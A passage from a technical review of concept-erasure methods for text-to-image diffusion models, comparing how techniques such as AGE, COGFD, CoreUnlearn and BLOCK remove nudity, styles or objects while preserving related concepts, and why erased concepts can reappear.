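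Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and preserving composition. ACE is an exception, since it removed nearly all the nudity while its average score on the main composition benchmark stayed at 0.321. But it lost about 15% on the rewritten prompts, so it harmed the base more than it harmed bananas and dogs, as one would expect from the overlap between "nude" and "person".

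If concepts are stored additively, removing nudity should not make a model worse at drawing a green banana. The observed loss suggests damage to whatever process joins colours to objects. The clearest case is AdvUnlearn, which drew single objects as well as the unedited model (scores of 0.931 and 0.925) but often failed with two. Retraining the text encoder may have disturbed its later layers, which Toker and colleagues linked to relations between objects, while leaving individual objects intact.

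Results for UCE suggest that attribute leakage can have a different cause. Removing nudity with UCE barely changed the colour score, but in Saha and colleagues' tests UCE raised leakage from 35% to 52% when one of the two objects was the erasure target. The two studies erased different concepts, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, they fit the idea that a colour sometimes moves to another object because its own is missing, even when the model can still match colours to objects.

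## Selective erasure: removing the modifier or the link and keeping the base

Removing nudity while keeping "person" requires deciding which part of the compound to change and what the model should generate when prompted with the whole compound. ESD and UCE handle both crudely, by pushing the model away from the entire target or by replacing the target with an empty prompt or a generic word. Several newer methods are more selective about the part they change or the replacement they use.

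### The base as an anchor

The obvious anchor for a compound is its base. For example, Kumari and colleagues mapped "Grumpy Cat" to "cat". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the base is the best anchor.

They started by measuring how far the damage from an erasure spreads. Their test set has 25 kinds of object in five groups of five: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. To find relatives of the English springer, a breed of spaniel, they generated 500 pictures of one and counted how often an image classifier listed another breed among its ten best guesses. The Clumber spaniel appeared 315 times and the Border collie 39 times. They then erased concepts one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using an empty prompt as the anchor, and calculated:

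damage to B from erasing A = share of B pictures recognised before − share recognised after

A picture counted as recognised if the right name was among the classifier's five best guesses. By this measure, erasing a concept seriously harmed only closely related concepts. Erasing the springer harmed the model's pictures of other dogs but had little effect on most of the vehicles and buildings. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity had little effect on any of the groups. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small structure that holds church bells, which got worse whatever the researchers erased. The unedited model drew these two correctly only about 60 to 80% of the time, so even a small disturbance may have spoiled them.

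This looks more encouraging than Saha and colleagues' results, in which erasure badly damaged unrelated objects. The lenient scoring probably explains part of the difference. When Bui and colleagues counted only the classifier's top prediction, the pattern was less clear and weaker damage appeared elsewhere.

The damage was also asymmetric, since erasing A could harm B more than erasing B harmed A. The angle between the two concept vectors alone does not predict this. It is the same in both directions, so projecting out either concept should remove the same fraction of the other. Some of the asymmetry may come from concepts like the oboe, which are easily damaged when other concepts are erased but cause little damage when erased themselves.

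Bui and colleagues next erased one concept from each of the five groups, using seven anchors. A synonym did the least damage but barely erased the target. Unrelated concepts worked about as well as an empty prompt. The best anchor in every group was a sibling, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. The base was a worse anchor. Mapping "English springer" to "dog" still harmed the other breeds, and bases such as "truck" also made the erasure slightly weaker.

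One possible reason is that another spaniel looks more like a springer than a typical dog does, so the model has to change less. If so, the best anchor for "nude person" might be "person in a swimsuit" rather than "person". But a dog breed is less clearly a base plus a modifier than "nude person" is, and an image model prompted with "a person" usually draws a clothed one, so the difference between the two anchors could be small.

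### Searching for the anchor automatically

Choosing siblings by hand is slow when there are many targets. AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), the method that Bui and colleagues built on these findings, searches for an anchor while it trains the model. With the prompt's embedding written as c for the target and c* for the anchor, it works on this sum:

‖new ε(c) − old ε(c*)‖² + λ ‖new ε(c*) − old ε(c*)‖²

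Training changes the model's weights to minimise the sum, so that the target produces the anchor's output and the anchor keeps its own. This alternates with a search that changes the anchor to maximise the sum. Making the first term large rules out synonyms, because their output is too close to the target's, and making the second large selects the concept that the edit is currently harming most. According to the locality finding, this is usually a close relative of the target. The anchor can be a mixture of up to 100 concepts, though the settings favour a few.

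In the main test, the researchers erased five of ten object classes at once and kept the other five:

| Method | Erased classes not recognised | Kept classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

The ten classes include churches, parachutes and French horns, which have little in common, so this test would not reveal damage to a base. A larger test by Bui and colleagues comes closer to doing so. They erased all 25 of their original concepts and checked 25 related ones, such as the Chihuahua and the red fox, along with 50 unrelated classes. With a hand-picked list of possible anchors, AGE kept 91.8% of these recognisable, compared with 72.1% for ESD and almost none for UCE. AGE also erased less than ESD (68.6% of target pictures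 were no longer recognised, against 78.3%), so some of its better retention came from weaker erasure. The test did not include prompts for plain "dog", so it did not check that base directly.

The list of candidate anchors matters a great deal. When ChatGPT supplied the list, the search replaced "church" with "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". In that run, the kept classes scored 96.5%, but only 41.8% of the target pictures became unrecognisable.

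For nudity, AGE's search selected anchors such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". Exposed body parts appeared in 1.5% of AGE's test images, compared with 2.4% for ESD. FID was the only check on other content, and it can miss damage to a single concept. In Kim and colleagues' test for "person", AGE scored below both UCE and ESD, so an anchor close to nudity did not protect the base of "nude person" especially well.

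### The base as something to protect

An editor can also protect the base directly, whatever the anchor is. ReCARE does this with a list of words. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does it by restricting which changes training can make.

Erasing many related concepts can damage the broader concept they share. As Tu and colleagues removed more celebrities from Stable Diffusion, its pictures of "person" visibly deteriorated. They call "person" the supertype and each celebrity, a person with a distinctive face, a subtype. Their method uses a language model to sort the targets into groups under a supertype, such as jays, macaws and bald eagles under "bird", and each group shares one set of added weights. They train these weights to reduce the attention that a target's name receives in the part of the picture where the target appears,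 and train on the rest of the picture in the ordinary way.

The protection comes from the form of the added weights. For an input h, an edited layer computes:

output = W h + A B h

W is the original matrix. B compresses the input to a few numbers, and A expands them again. Tu and colleagues choose B in advance so that it is at right angles to the directions the supertype uses, then freeze it and train only A. For an input that lies entirely in those directions, B h is zero, so nothing that A learns can change the output. They show that training A in this way has the same effect as changing W directly and then discarding the part of the change that B rules out:

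allowed change = ordinary change × BᵀB

The earlier example with vectors b and m shows why this could help with a compound. The edit can't change the base b, but it can remove the part of the modifier m that is at right angles to b, which turns b + m into (1 + c) b, where c is their overlap. "Nude person" would become a slightly exaggerated "person". However, "nude" also loses most of its meaning everywhere else, and when the overlap is 0.8, only 0.6 of the modifier's length can be removed.

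Real layers only approximate this. The encoder gives "person" a different vector in each prompt, and the guarantee covers only vectors inside the protected directions. Still, Tu and colleagues make the supertype a separate part of their objective, and looking at pictures of "person" after each round of erasure is a check that would expose damage to a base. They report a better balance of erasure and preservation than earlier methods on a mixture of celebrities, objects and pornographic content. Most of those targets are named individuals or kinds of thing, so erasure removes whatever distinguishes a subtype rather than a modifier with its own meaning.

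Saha and colleagues found that erasing "vehicle" hardly affected cars, yet erasing many individual celebrities degraded "person". If the model built each member of a category from a shared base, erasing the category should damage its members at least as easily as erasing the members damages the category. The pattern fits better with Chefer and colleagues' finding that "president" is largely a mixture of particular presidents. A base concept may depend partly on its examples, in which case erasing enough of them also removes some of the base.

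### Erasing the link between harmless parts

In a picture of a child drinking wine, only the link between the parts is harmful, as in the fake picture of a politician in handcuffs. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called COGFD for such cases.

It begins with wording. Blocking "kids drink wine" achieves little if "a minor sipping alcohol at a party" still works, so COGFD uses two copies of GPT-4 to draw up what Nie and colleagues call a concept logic graph. One copy proposes entries and the other checks them. The graph has three kinds of connection:

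- **Conjunction** links a combination to its parts: "kids drink wine" to "kid", "drink" and "wine".
- **Equivalence** links wordings that mean the same, such as "children consume wine".
- **Inclusion** links more specific or closely related cases, such as "minor imbibes wine".

The checking is useful. The first copy listed "youth drinks beverage" under underage drinking, and the second had it changed to "alcoholic beverages".

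The method then trains the model on combinations from the graph. For any prompt p, it measures how far the edited model has moved from a frozen copy of the original:

D(p) = Σ (over the early steps) ‖new ε(z, p, t) − old ε(z, p, t)‖

loss = α exp(−D(combination)) + (1 − α) exp(D(part 1) + D(part 2) + …)

The first term falls as the edited model's response to the combination moves away from the original. It levels off near zero, so once the response is very different, changing it further lowers the term very little. The second term rises if the response to any part changes. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1 and trained only the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

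Restricting training to the early denoising steps was important. After training on the first quarter of the steps, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 33.1 to 22.4 for combinations but only from 31.4 to 29.8 for the separate parts. Training on the last quarter left the combinations at 31.0. This agrees with Doan and colleagues' experiment on pairs of handwritten digits, where the early steps also determined how the parts went together.

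Without the conjunction links, COGFD has no parts to protect, and the parts' score dropped to 25.0. Pushing a combination away therefore harms its parts unless they are protected. Even with protection, COGFD did not fully separate the combination from its parts. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.82 during training, the lowest of the five methods compared. The highest was 0.99.

### Testing both parts in other combinations

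Nie and colleagues also ran the best test so far of whether an edit spares both parts of a compound. They took 100 pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style, and erased each pair. They then asked for the same object in other styles and the same style with other objects. A classifier checked whether the part shared with the target was still there:

| Method | Object, in other styles | Style, on other objects |
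|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

If the object is the base and the style is the modifier, SalUn mostly removed the modifier, Forget-Me-Not did more harm to the base, and ESD damaged both. COGFD kept both fairly well. Most of its small loss on objects was unrelated to overlap with the erased pair, because even objects outside that pair scored only 94.6%. For styles, sharing a part with the target lowered the score by about five points.

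In this comparison, however, the researchers trained every model until the classifier could find neither the object nor the style in pictures of the target. A request for a cat in a sketch style then produced neither a recognisable cat nor a recognisable sketch. Someone removing the link would usually prefer a cat in some other style. COGFD's loss has no anchor, so it does not specify which part to keep when a prompt contains both.

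Style is also among the easiest modifiers to separate from an object. Style and object come close to being causally separable, which Wang, Gui and colleagues found necessary for concepts to combine by addition, whereas "nude" and "person" do not.

For harmful themes, Nie and colleagues trained on one combination, such as "child drinking wine", and generated 495 pictures from 99 other wordings. People judged the results for ten themes, including drunk driving and smoking during pregnancy, and COGFD produced the fewest inappropriate pictures for every theme. But only COGFD trained on a list of related wordings from GPT-4, so much of its advantage may come from the list rather than the loss. A similar list could presumably help ESD or UCE erase more, but it would not help them preserve the parts of the combination, such as "child" and "wine".

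### Splitting the guidance difference

COGFD uses words to identify the parts of a concept. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) instead looks for the part to remove inside the model's predictions. It trains a small network to split the guidance difference, which is what the prompt adds to the picture at a given step, into four components that sum to the original.

Nothing in a sum determines what each component should contain, so the training gives them roles. It repeats the calculation with different starting noise for the image, and again with random noise added to the prompt's embedding. It then swaps components between versions. If two components are supposed to be unaffected by the image noise, the network should rebuild the same guidance difference when it takes those two from the other version. The four roles are:

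| Component | Changes with the image noise | Changes with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues reason that a concept should depend on the words rather than on incidental details of one image, so they change component 2 and keep the others fixed. Fine-tuning pushes component 2 away from its original value until the change reaches 3% of the length of the guidance difference. A separate term keeps the response to an empty prompt unchanged, and the method needs no anchor.

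On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhao and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time. Afterwards, a classifier recognised the erased class in 9.4% of pictures and the other classes in 87.8%, compared with 90.5% for both before the edit. Kumari and colleagues' method erased slightly more, with 7.2% for the erased class, but preserved less, with 82.9% for the others. UCE scored 1.9% and 76.8%. All the methods could use only the empty prompt to preserve other abilities, which put UCE at a disadvantage because it normally uses a list of concepts to keep. On Stable Diffusion 2, the advantage over Kumari and colleagues' method almost disappeared. Zhao and colleagues' method scored 90.4% on the other classes against 88.5%, but the classifier recognised the erased class slightly more often.

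Component 2 is probably not a semantic modifier. The method defines it by what makes it vary, and both words in "nude person" come from the prompt. The contribution of "person" should be as steady across pictures, and as sensitive to changes in the text, as that of "nude". Random noise in the embedding disturbs both words at once, so nothing in the training separates them into different components. For an object such as a church, component 2 may hold most of what makes it a church.

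An experiment in the paper also suggests that component 2 does not carry the concept alone. Zhao and colleagues changed each of the other components instead, and every version largely removed the target. Changing component 3 preserved other concepts well but erased less. The better balance between erasure and preservation may come partly from making a small change, whichever component it affects.

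The tests could not have revealed damage to a base. The ten object classes share no meaningful base. After removing nudity, the researchers checked retention with prompts for ImageNet categories, almost all of which are animals and objects, so the effect on pictures of clothed people is unknown. With a stronger setting, the number of exposed body parts detected fell from 815 to 80, close to the 76 achieved by the best competing method. Zhao and colleagues also say that the method remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

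### Subtracting the picture without the modifier

A more direct way to isolate a modifier is to compare pictures that differ only in that modifier. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this for broad targets such as sexual content and violence. They write 400 prompts that contain the target and a matching version of each without it. For example, in a prompt set in a dressing room, "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing", while the couple, the light and the camera angle stay the same.

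The model draws four pictures for each version. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and the method subtracts each "without" vector from each "with" vector. Since the couple and the room appear in both versions, they should largely cancel and leave the modifier. This gives 16 differences per prompt and 6,400 per target. K-means clustering sorts them into 16 groups, and the average of each group becomes a "prototype". For each prototype, the method learns an artificial prompt whose CLIP vector points in the same direction.

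During generation, the method finds the prototype p closest to the user's prompt. If the match is good enough, it subtracts that prototype's guidance:

guided prediction = ε(z) + α [ε(z, c) − ε(z)] − β [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

Of these methods, this one arguably comes closest to targeting the modifier itself, at least in how it chooses what to subtract. It can also represent the modifier with several vectors instead of one, which makes sense if a modifier adds something different to different bases, as "male" does in Concept Algebra. Cai and colleagues used one prototype for an art style, two for a cartoon character and 16 for a broad target.

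Like psychological prototypes, these prototypes are averages of a sort, but they differ in three ways. First, a psychological prototype summarises the members of a category, so the prototype of "apple" describes an apple. Cai and colleagues average differences between pictures, so their prototypes describe what changes when the target is added. Second, an adjective can select and alter the colour attribute of a psychological prototype, but a cluster average has no separately weighted attributes to select. Third, a category normally has one prototype in Smith and colleagues' model, while Cai and colleagues can choose how many to use for a single target.

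The clusters depend heavily on the training pictures and the prompts. Cai and colleagues listed the words whose vectors were closest to each cluster. For sexual content, several clusters matched words for nudity, others matched lingerie or pin-up pictures, and one had no clear meaning. For "illegal activity", five of the 16 clusters were about graffiti and other painted walls. One cluster for "violence" was closest to "stadiums", "cheerleader" and "kickoff". The matches are weak, with similarities mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, but they suggest that the method could do harm, for example if a prompt for a football match activated a prototype meant for violence.

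On the standard set of 4,703 prompts, a detector flagged 35.6% of the original model's pictures as inappropriate, compared with 5.2% of those made with the prototypes. For prompts about sexual content, the figure fell from 54.5% to 1.7%. When the researchers erased artists' styles, the styles they meant to keep changed less than with any other method tested. In the tests on adversarial prompts, though, ordinary pictures changed more than with ESD (FID of 45.1 versus 33.3).

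None of these measurements tests the base on its own. The model still drew an ordinary dog after Snoopy was erased, which is encouraging but is only one example. The matched prompts would make a good test of whether the model keeps "person" after sexual content is removed, because half of them describe the same scenes with clothed people. As with Safe Latent Diffusion, anyone who runs the model can delete the extra step.

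### Replacing a layer in newer models

Most of this work was on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, but Kumar and colleagues built their method, BLOCK, for Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and two versions of Infinity, an autoregressive image generator. The architectures of these models differ, but each has a narrow layer that carries the text encoder's output into the part that generates the image, and BLOCK replaces that layer.

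The replacement is a transcoder, which has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the layer's output from its input rather than reproduce the input. For each token, it keeps the 32 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Kumar and colleagues trained the transcoder on 17,600 prompts covering 20 objects, alone and in ten styles. Training took only 10 to 100 minutes, depending on the model, because it does not involve the large image network.

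To erase a target, BLOCK finds every feature active on the target's tokens. It then rewrites those features' contributions so that their combined output matches that of an empty token. Each removal takes about a second or less.

BLOCK therefore cuts the whole of whatever the user names. It does not ask which of the 32 features are distinctive. If "cat" and "dog" shared a feature for animals, erasing "cat" would rewrite it for both. In practice the damage to other objects was small in three of the four models:

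| Model | Erased object still recognised | Other objects, before → after | Objects after erasing a style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 32.0% | 94.3% → 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Flux | 6.8% | 95.3% → 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Infinity-2B | 8.8% | 95.6% → 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Infinity-8B | 9.8% | 96.4% → 95.7% | 95.5% |

The last column is the most relevant to compounds. When the target is a style, the object is the base. The models could still draw objects almost as well as before, which is reasonable evidence that an editor can remove a style from a current type of model without losing the objects it applies to. This result fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the text encoder in Flux keeps the words of a phrase mostly separate.

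Kumar and colleagues report that BLOCK had an 88.6% success rate at erasing the styles themselves on Flux, compared with 67.4% for UCE. But the unedited Flux produced the requested style in only 31.8% of pictures, so doing nothing would have scored about 68%. UCE therefore did no better than leaving the model unedited, while BLOCK reduced the style from about 32% of pictures to 11%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK's success rate was 71% for styles in the transcoder's training prompts and 53% for styles missing from them, so the features partly depend on what those prompts covered.

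Kumar and colleagues describe the edit as permanent, because deleting the transcoder would break the model. This holds if a company releases only the edited model. But the original weights of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are already public, so anyone could use them to put the old layer back.

BLOCK also reduced nudity in Flux's images. Detections fell from 605 to 153, compared with 173 for UCE, and FID rose slightly, from 21.3 to 22.8. If the user names only "nude" or "nudity" as the target, BLOCK should leave most of the features for "person" alone. The published evaluation counts exposed bodies and compares sets of images, so it doesn't measure whether the base concept "person" is preserved. A few hundred prompts for clothed people would show whether it is.

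## Overlap and recombination: two limits on clean removal

An editor who finds the right part of a compound to remove still faces two difficulties. The compound may overlap with other concepts inside the model, so changing it also changes them. The model may also be able to recombine the compound's parts if it keeps them.

### A theorem about overlap

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues argue that overlap forces every erasure method to do a minimum amount of damage. Their theorem uses these definitions:

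- Φ(p) is the model's activation for a prompt p, a vector that summarises its internal response. In most of the experiments it comes from one cross-attention layer, halfway through generation.
- A concept's region is the set of activations for all prompts whose pictures contain that concept. The theorem widens each region by a fixed radius to include nearby activations.
- κ is the share of the target's region, by volume, that also lies in the region of at least one other concept.
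- An edit achieves robust erasure at level ε if, for every possible prompt, the chance that the picture shows the target is at most ε.
- An edit has preservation error γ if it moves the activations for prompts about other concepts by less than γ on average.

The theorem also assumes that the model behaves smoothly. If an activation moves by a distance d, the chance that the picture shows a given concept changes by at most L × d, where L is a constant. The proof then has three steps:

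1. Take a prompt that always produced the target. Its chance of doing so must fall from 1 to ε or less, so its activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. Suppose that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts have activations in the overlap. These activations must move at least as far, so the average movement over all such prompts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.
3. The preservation error cannot be smaller than this average:

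γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Wang and colleagues estimated L at 0.174 by varying prompts and comparing the pictures. With that value and ε at 5%, the minimum average movement is 4.9 for "dog" (κ = 0.89) and 1.5 for "castle" (κ = 0.27). If κ is above zero, no method can achieve both perfect erasure (ε = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0).

### What the proof takes for granted

The supposition in the middle of the proof is its weakest part. κ is a share of the target's region, but the proof requires a share of the prompts about other concepts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they assume the second share is at least as large as the first. They say this holds if each concept's activations spread evenly over its region.

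An even spread would not be enough, however. Suppose the target's region has a volume of 1, the other regions have a combined volume of 100, and the overlap has a volume of 0.8. Then κ is 0.8, but the overlap makes up only 0.8% of the other regions. The study's figures have the same problem. The κ of 0.89 for "dog" comes from five neighbouring concepts, while the test list contains 64 concepts besides "dog". If every prompt about those five neighbours fell in the overlap and no others did, the overlap would contain 5/64, or about 8%, of the prompts about other concepts. The minimum damage would then be less than a tenth of what the theorem states.

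The proof also assumes that an edit moves everything in the widened region as far as it moves the target, which smoothness does not require. Suppose that the activation for "a donkey in a field" is close to the one for "a horse in a field", but the model always produces a donkey for it. That prompt already satisfies the definition of robust erasure for horses, so its activation does not have to move at all. More generally, if a prompt originally had a chance g of producing the target, the smoothness condition forces a movement of only (g − ε)/L, and none if g is below ε. The theorem's assumptions force changes only to prompts that sometimes produced the target before the edit. Whether erasing horses also makes the model worse at producing donkeys depends on how precisely the method can edit.

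Finally, γ measures movement inside the model, which need not make the pictures worse. Smoothness means that a small movement cannot change a picture's content much, but a large movement may not change it much either. The theorem gives a plausible reason to expect damage to concentrate on concepts closely related to the target, but it does not prove that this damage is unavoidable.

### Thirteen methods on five targets

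Wang and colleagues also tested the trade-off directly. They erased "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with thirteen methods. To estimate κ, they collected activations for 50 prompts per concept and counted how many of the target's activations were as close to a neighbour's activation as they typically are to each other.

They tested each edited model with prompts that named the target, indirect prompts that only suggested it, and prompts for its neighbours and for unrelated concepts. An indirect prompt for a horse might mention a jockey at a racetrack. CLIP labelled the pictures. The table gives averages over the five targets for six of the methods, with the last two columns relative to the unedited model:

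| Method | Target erased | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | 81% | 11% | 89% | 99% |
| SEOT | 83% | 25% | 85% | 99% |
| ESD | 81% | 21% | 81% | 97% |
| AdvUnlearn | 99% | 9% | 72% | 99% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 100% | 1% | 59% | 89% |
| STEREO | 99% | 4% | 18% | 71% |

On average, none of the thirteen methods both erased more than 90% of the target and preserved more than 80% of its neighbours. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the parts of the model most associated with the target, came closest, with 94% erasure and 76% preservation. Some methods passed both thresholds on single targets. SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation, scored 98% on both measures for "castle".

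The damage also grew with κ. STEREO shows this most clearly because it erased all five targets almost completely:

| Target | κ | Neighbours preserved by STEREO | Neighbours that are kinds of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32% | Unclear |
| Cat | 0.77 | 28% | 1 of 5 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 15% | 4 of 7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14% | 4 of 5 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2% | 5 of 5 |

The last column is not from the study, and it suggests another explanation. The neighbours of "dog" (puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers) are all dogs. Robust erasure must hold for every prompt, so a model that has fully lost dogs should not draw a labrador either. STEREO's 2% therefore looks more like successful erasure than collateral damage. For "cat", four of the five neighbours are other species, such as lynxes and tigers, so the 28% mostly reflects real damage. Among the four animals, κ and the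 share of neighbours that are kinds of the target rise in the same order, so these results cannot separate their effects.

Five further targets allow a better comparison because every neighbour of "snake", "fish", "tree" and "car" is a kind of the target, as are most neighbours of "butterfly". As κ rose from 0.37 for snakes to 0.83 for cars, the share of neighbours preserved, averaged over four methods, fell from 65% to 59%. The direction agrees with the theorem, but the effect is small.

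With these targets, a method can also count as successful even though the model still draws many examples of the target. ESD passed both marks for "snake", erasing 98% of snakes and preserving 81% of the neighbours, which included cobras, pythons and rattlesnakes. Saha and colleagues likewise found that models could still draw cars after "vehicle" was erased, but they counted this as a failure.

Measurements of activations inside the model support the theorem somewhat better. STEREO moved the activations for neighbours by 76 units on average for "castle" and by 233 to 257 for the four animals. Dividing κ(1 − ε) by these distances gives almost the same L for all five targets, as the theorem predicts for a method that does no more damage than necessary. But that L is about 0.0034, roughly a fiftieth of the value estimated by varying prompts. The two estimates use different layers and different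 ways of combining activations, so neither can confirm the other. STEREO also probably does more damage than necessary, since it preserved 32% of the neighbours of "castle" while SEOT preserved 98%.

### Overlap in other models

κ depends on where and when researchers measure it. For "castle", it was 0.77 after 10 of the 50 denoising steps, 0.27 after 25 and 0.20 after 40. Early in generation, castles therefore overlapped with their neighbours almost as much as cats did. The ranking of the targets was more stable than the values.

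In SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, Wang and colleagues erased three targets with ESD:

| Target | κ in SDXL | Target erased | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 91% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77% |

Preservation again falls as κ rises, although with three targets this order would occur by chance one time in six. ESD passed the marks of 90% erasure and 80% preservation for cats and castles despite substantial overlap, so this much overlap does not always prevent a method from reaching both.

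FLUX has no cross-attention layer like the one used for the other measurements. A substitute measure gave a κ close to 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so it could not test the theorem. Erasure still selectively harmed the target's neighbours. After ESD removed "dog", "cat" or "castle" from FLUX, the model preserved only 36 to 41% of neighbours but 95 to 99% of unrelated concepts.

The text encoders also differed, with κ at 1 for nine of ten concepts in SDXL's CLIP encoder and 0 for all five targets in FLUX's T5 encoder. The T5 result fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that FLUX's encoder mostly keeps the items in a prompt separate. If it does, much of the overlap in FLUX must arise in the image network. However, κ was 0 partly because the method counts only neighbours that pass a closeness threshold, and in T5 even "puppy" was too far from "dog" to count.

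### Why κ does not work for compounds

Wang and colleagues tested only objects and list harmful content among the concepts that remain untested. Every picture of a nude person shows a person, so under their definitions the region for "nude person" lies entirely inside the region for "person". If "person" is on the list of concepts to keep, κ is therefore exactly 1, however the model stores either concept. The same is true of "red car" and "car". Even "castle" would have a κ close to 1 if the list included "sky".

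The theorem would then predict the greatest possible damage for every compound. But keeping "person" does not require keeping the pictures of nude people, because an operator who removes nudity wants to change only those pictures.

The more useful share is the reverse, the fraction of pictures from prompts about people that contain nudity. If it is 2%, erasing nudity has to change the model's response in about 2% of cases, and that change is the purpose of the edit, not a side effect. Nothing in the definitions requires the other 98% to change. But when the target is the base, such as "person", erasing it has to remove nude people too, just as erasing "dog" has to remove labradors.

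A fairer test would compare "nude person" with a concept that should survive, such as "clothed person". No picture of one person shows both, but the model may still represent them similarly because they share bodies, poses and settings. If it does, imprecise edits will damage images of clothed people. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this damage varied greatly between methods. ReCARE removed most nudity while keeping people recognisable, so overlap does not seem to make it impossible to do both.

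### When the parts come back together

A model that has completely lost the concept "nude person" may still be able to build it from the concepts of clothed people and nude statues. Okawa and colleagues' unseen triangles and Shumailov and colleagues' tiger example both suggest that a model can build a compound concept without having stored it.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) applies this reasoning to retraining, which many researchers treat as the ideal form of unlearning. Even if a developer removed every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and trained a new model from scratch, the model might still draw something very like Spiderman, because the training data could include images such as people in Halloween costumes. To rule this out, the developer would also have to remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, which would make the model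 useless for many other purposes.

Researchers have regenerated erased concepts from concepts that edited models retained. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem using indirect prompts, which describe ordinary scenes and are not attacks. On average, the unedited model drew the target from 59% of these prompts. SEOT, which preserved neighbours well, still drew it from 25%, and STEREO from 4%. The rates varied widely between targets. The unedited model drew a cat from 96% of the cat prompts but a castle from only 10% of the castle prompts, so a low rate for castles after erasure is little evidence of removal. For butterflies, ESD raised the rate from 12% to 29%, and EraseDiff raised it to 37%.

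When a horse appears in a scene with a jockey and a racetrack, the model still associates horses with racetracks and can still draw them. This does not show that the model built the horse from other concepts, because a jockey and a racetrack are not parts of a horse. To demonstrate recombination, researchers would need to know that the compound concept itself was gone, and most erasure methods do not achieve that.

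### Erased information that was never gone

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) examined models edited with nine methods to remove up to six concepts, including nudity, churches and Van Gogh's style. Text prompts no longer easily produced the erased concepts, but the models could still reproduce pictures of them from internal starting points that were not especially unlikely. In some cases these were about as likely as in an unedited model.

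This is strong evidence that the edited models can still generate such pictures, but weaker evidence that they retained the concepts. The analysis starts from an existing picture, and the models could also reproduce a scrambled picture of a church, though less accurately. The results may therefore partly reflect a general ability to reproduce images.

The tests that Lu and colleagues used to recover erased concepts did not all depend on reproducing a given picture, so they are better evidence that the knowledge remained. Three erasure methods resisted two of the tests well, but the models they produced drew unrelated concepts recognisably in only 52 to 60% of pictures, compared with 70 to 75% for the other four methods. Overlap with the target probably does not explain this damage, because the unrelated concepts have little in common with it. More likely, the three methods change the model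 too broadly.

The theorem's ε is the highest chance of producing the target from any single prompt, while the two studies measure the average chance over 100 to 235 indirect prompts. If some unusual prompt still produces the target reliably, ε is close to 1 and the theorem requires almost no damage. This may be true of most of the thirteen methods.

### Concepts that return after harmless training

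Erased concepts can also return when nobody is looking for them. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods and then trained the models further on other concepts of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of different celebrities. They call the return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". The table shows how often four of the models produced the erased concept before and after this extra training:

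| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 0% → 10% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 37% | 0% → over 99% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 10% → 27% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

ESD's erasure of celebrities disappeared almost completely. In a smaller test with MACE, only 20 training steps on 250 pictures brought back some of the celebrities. Some models also produced an erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car when prompted for an airplane.

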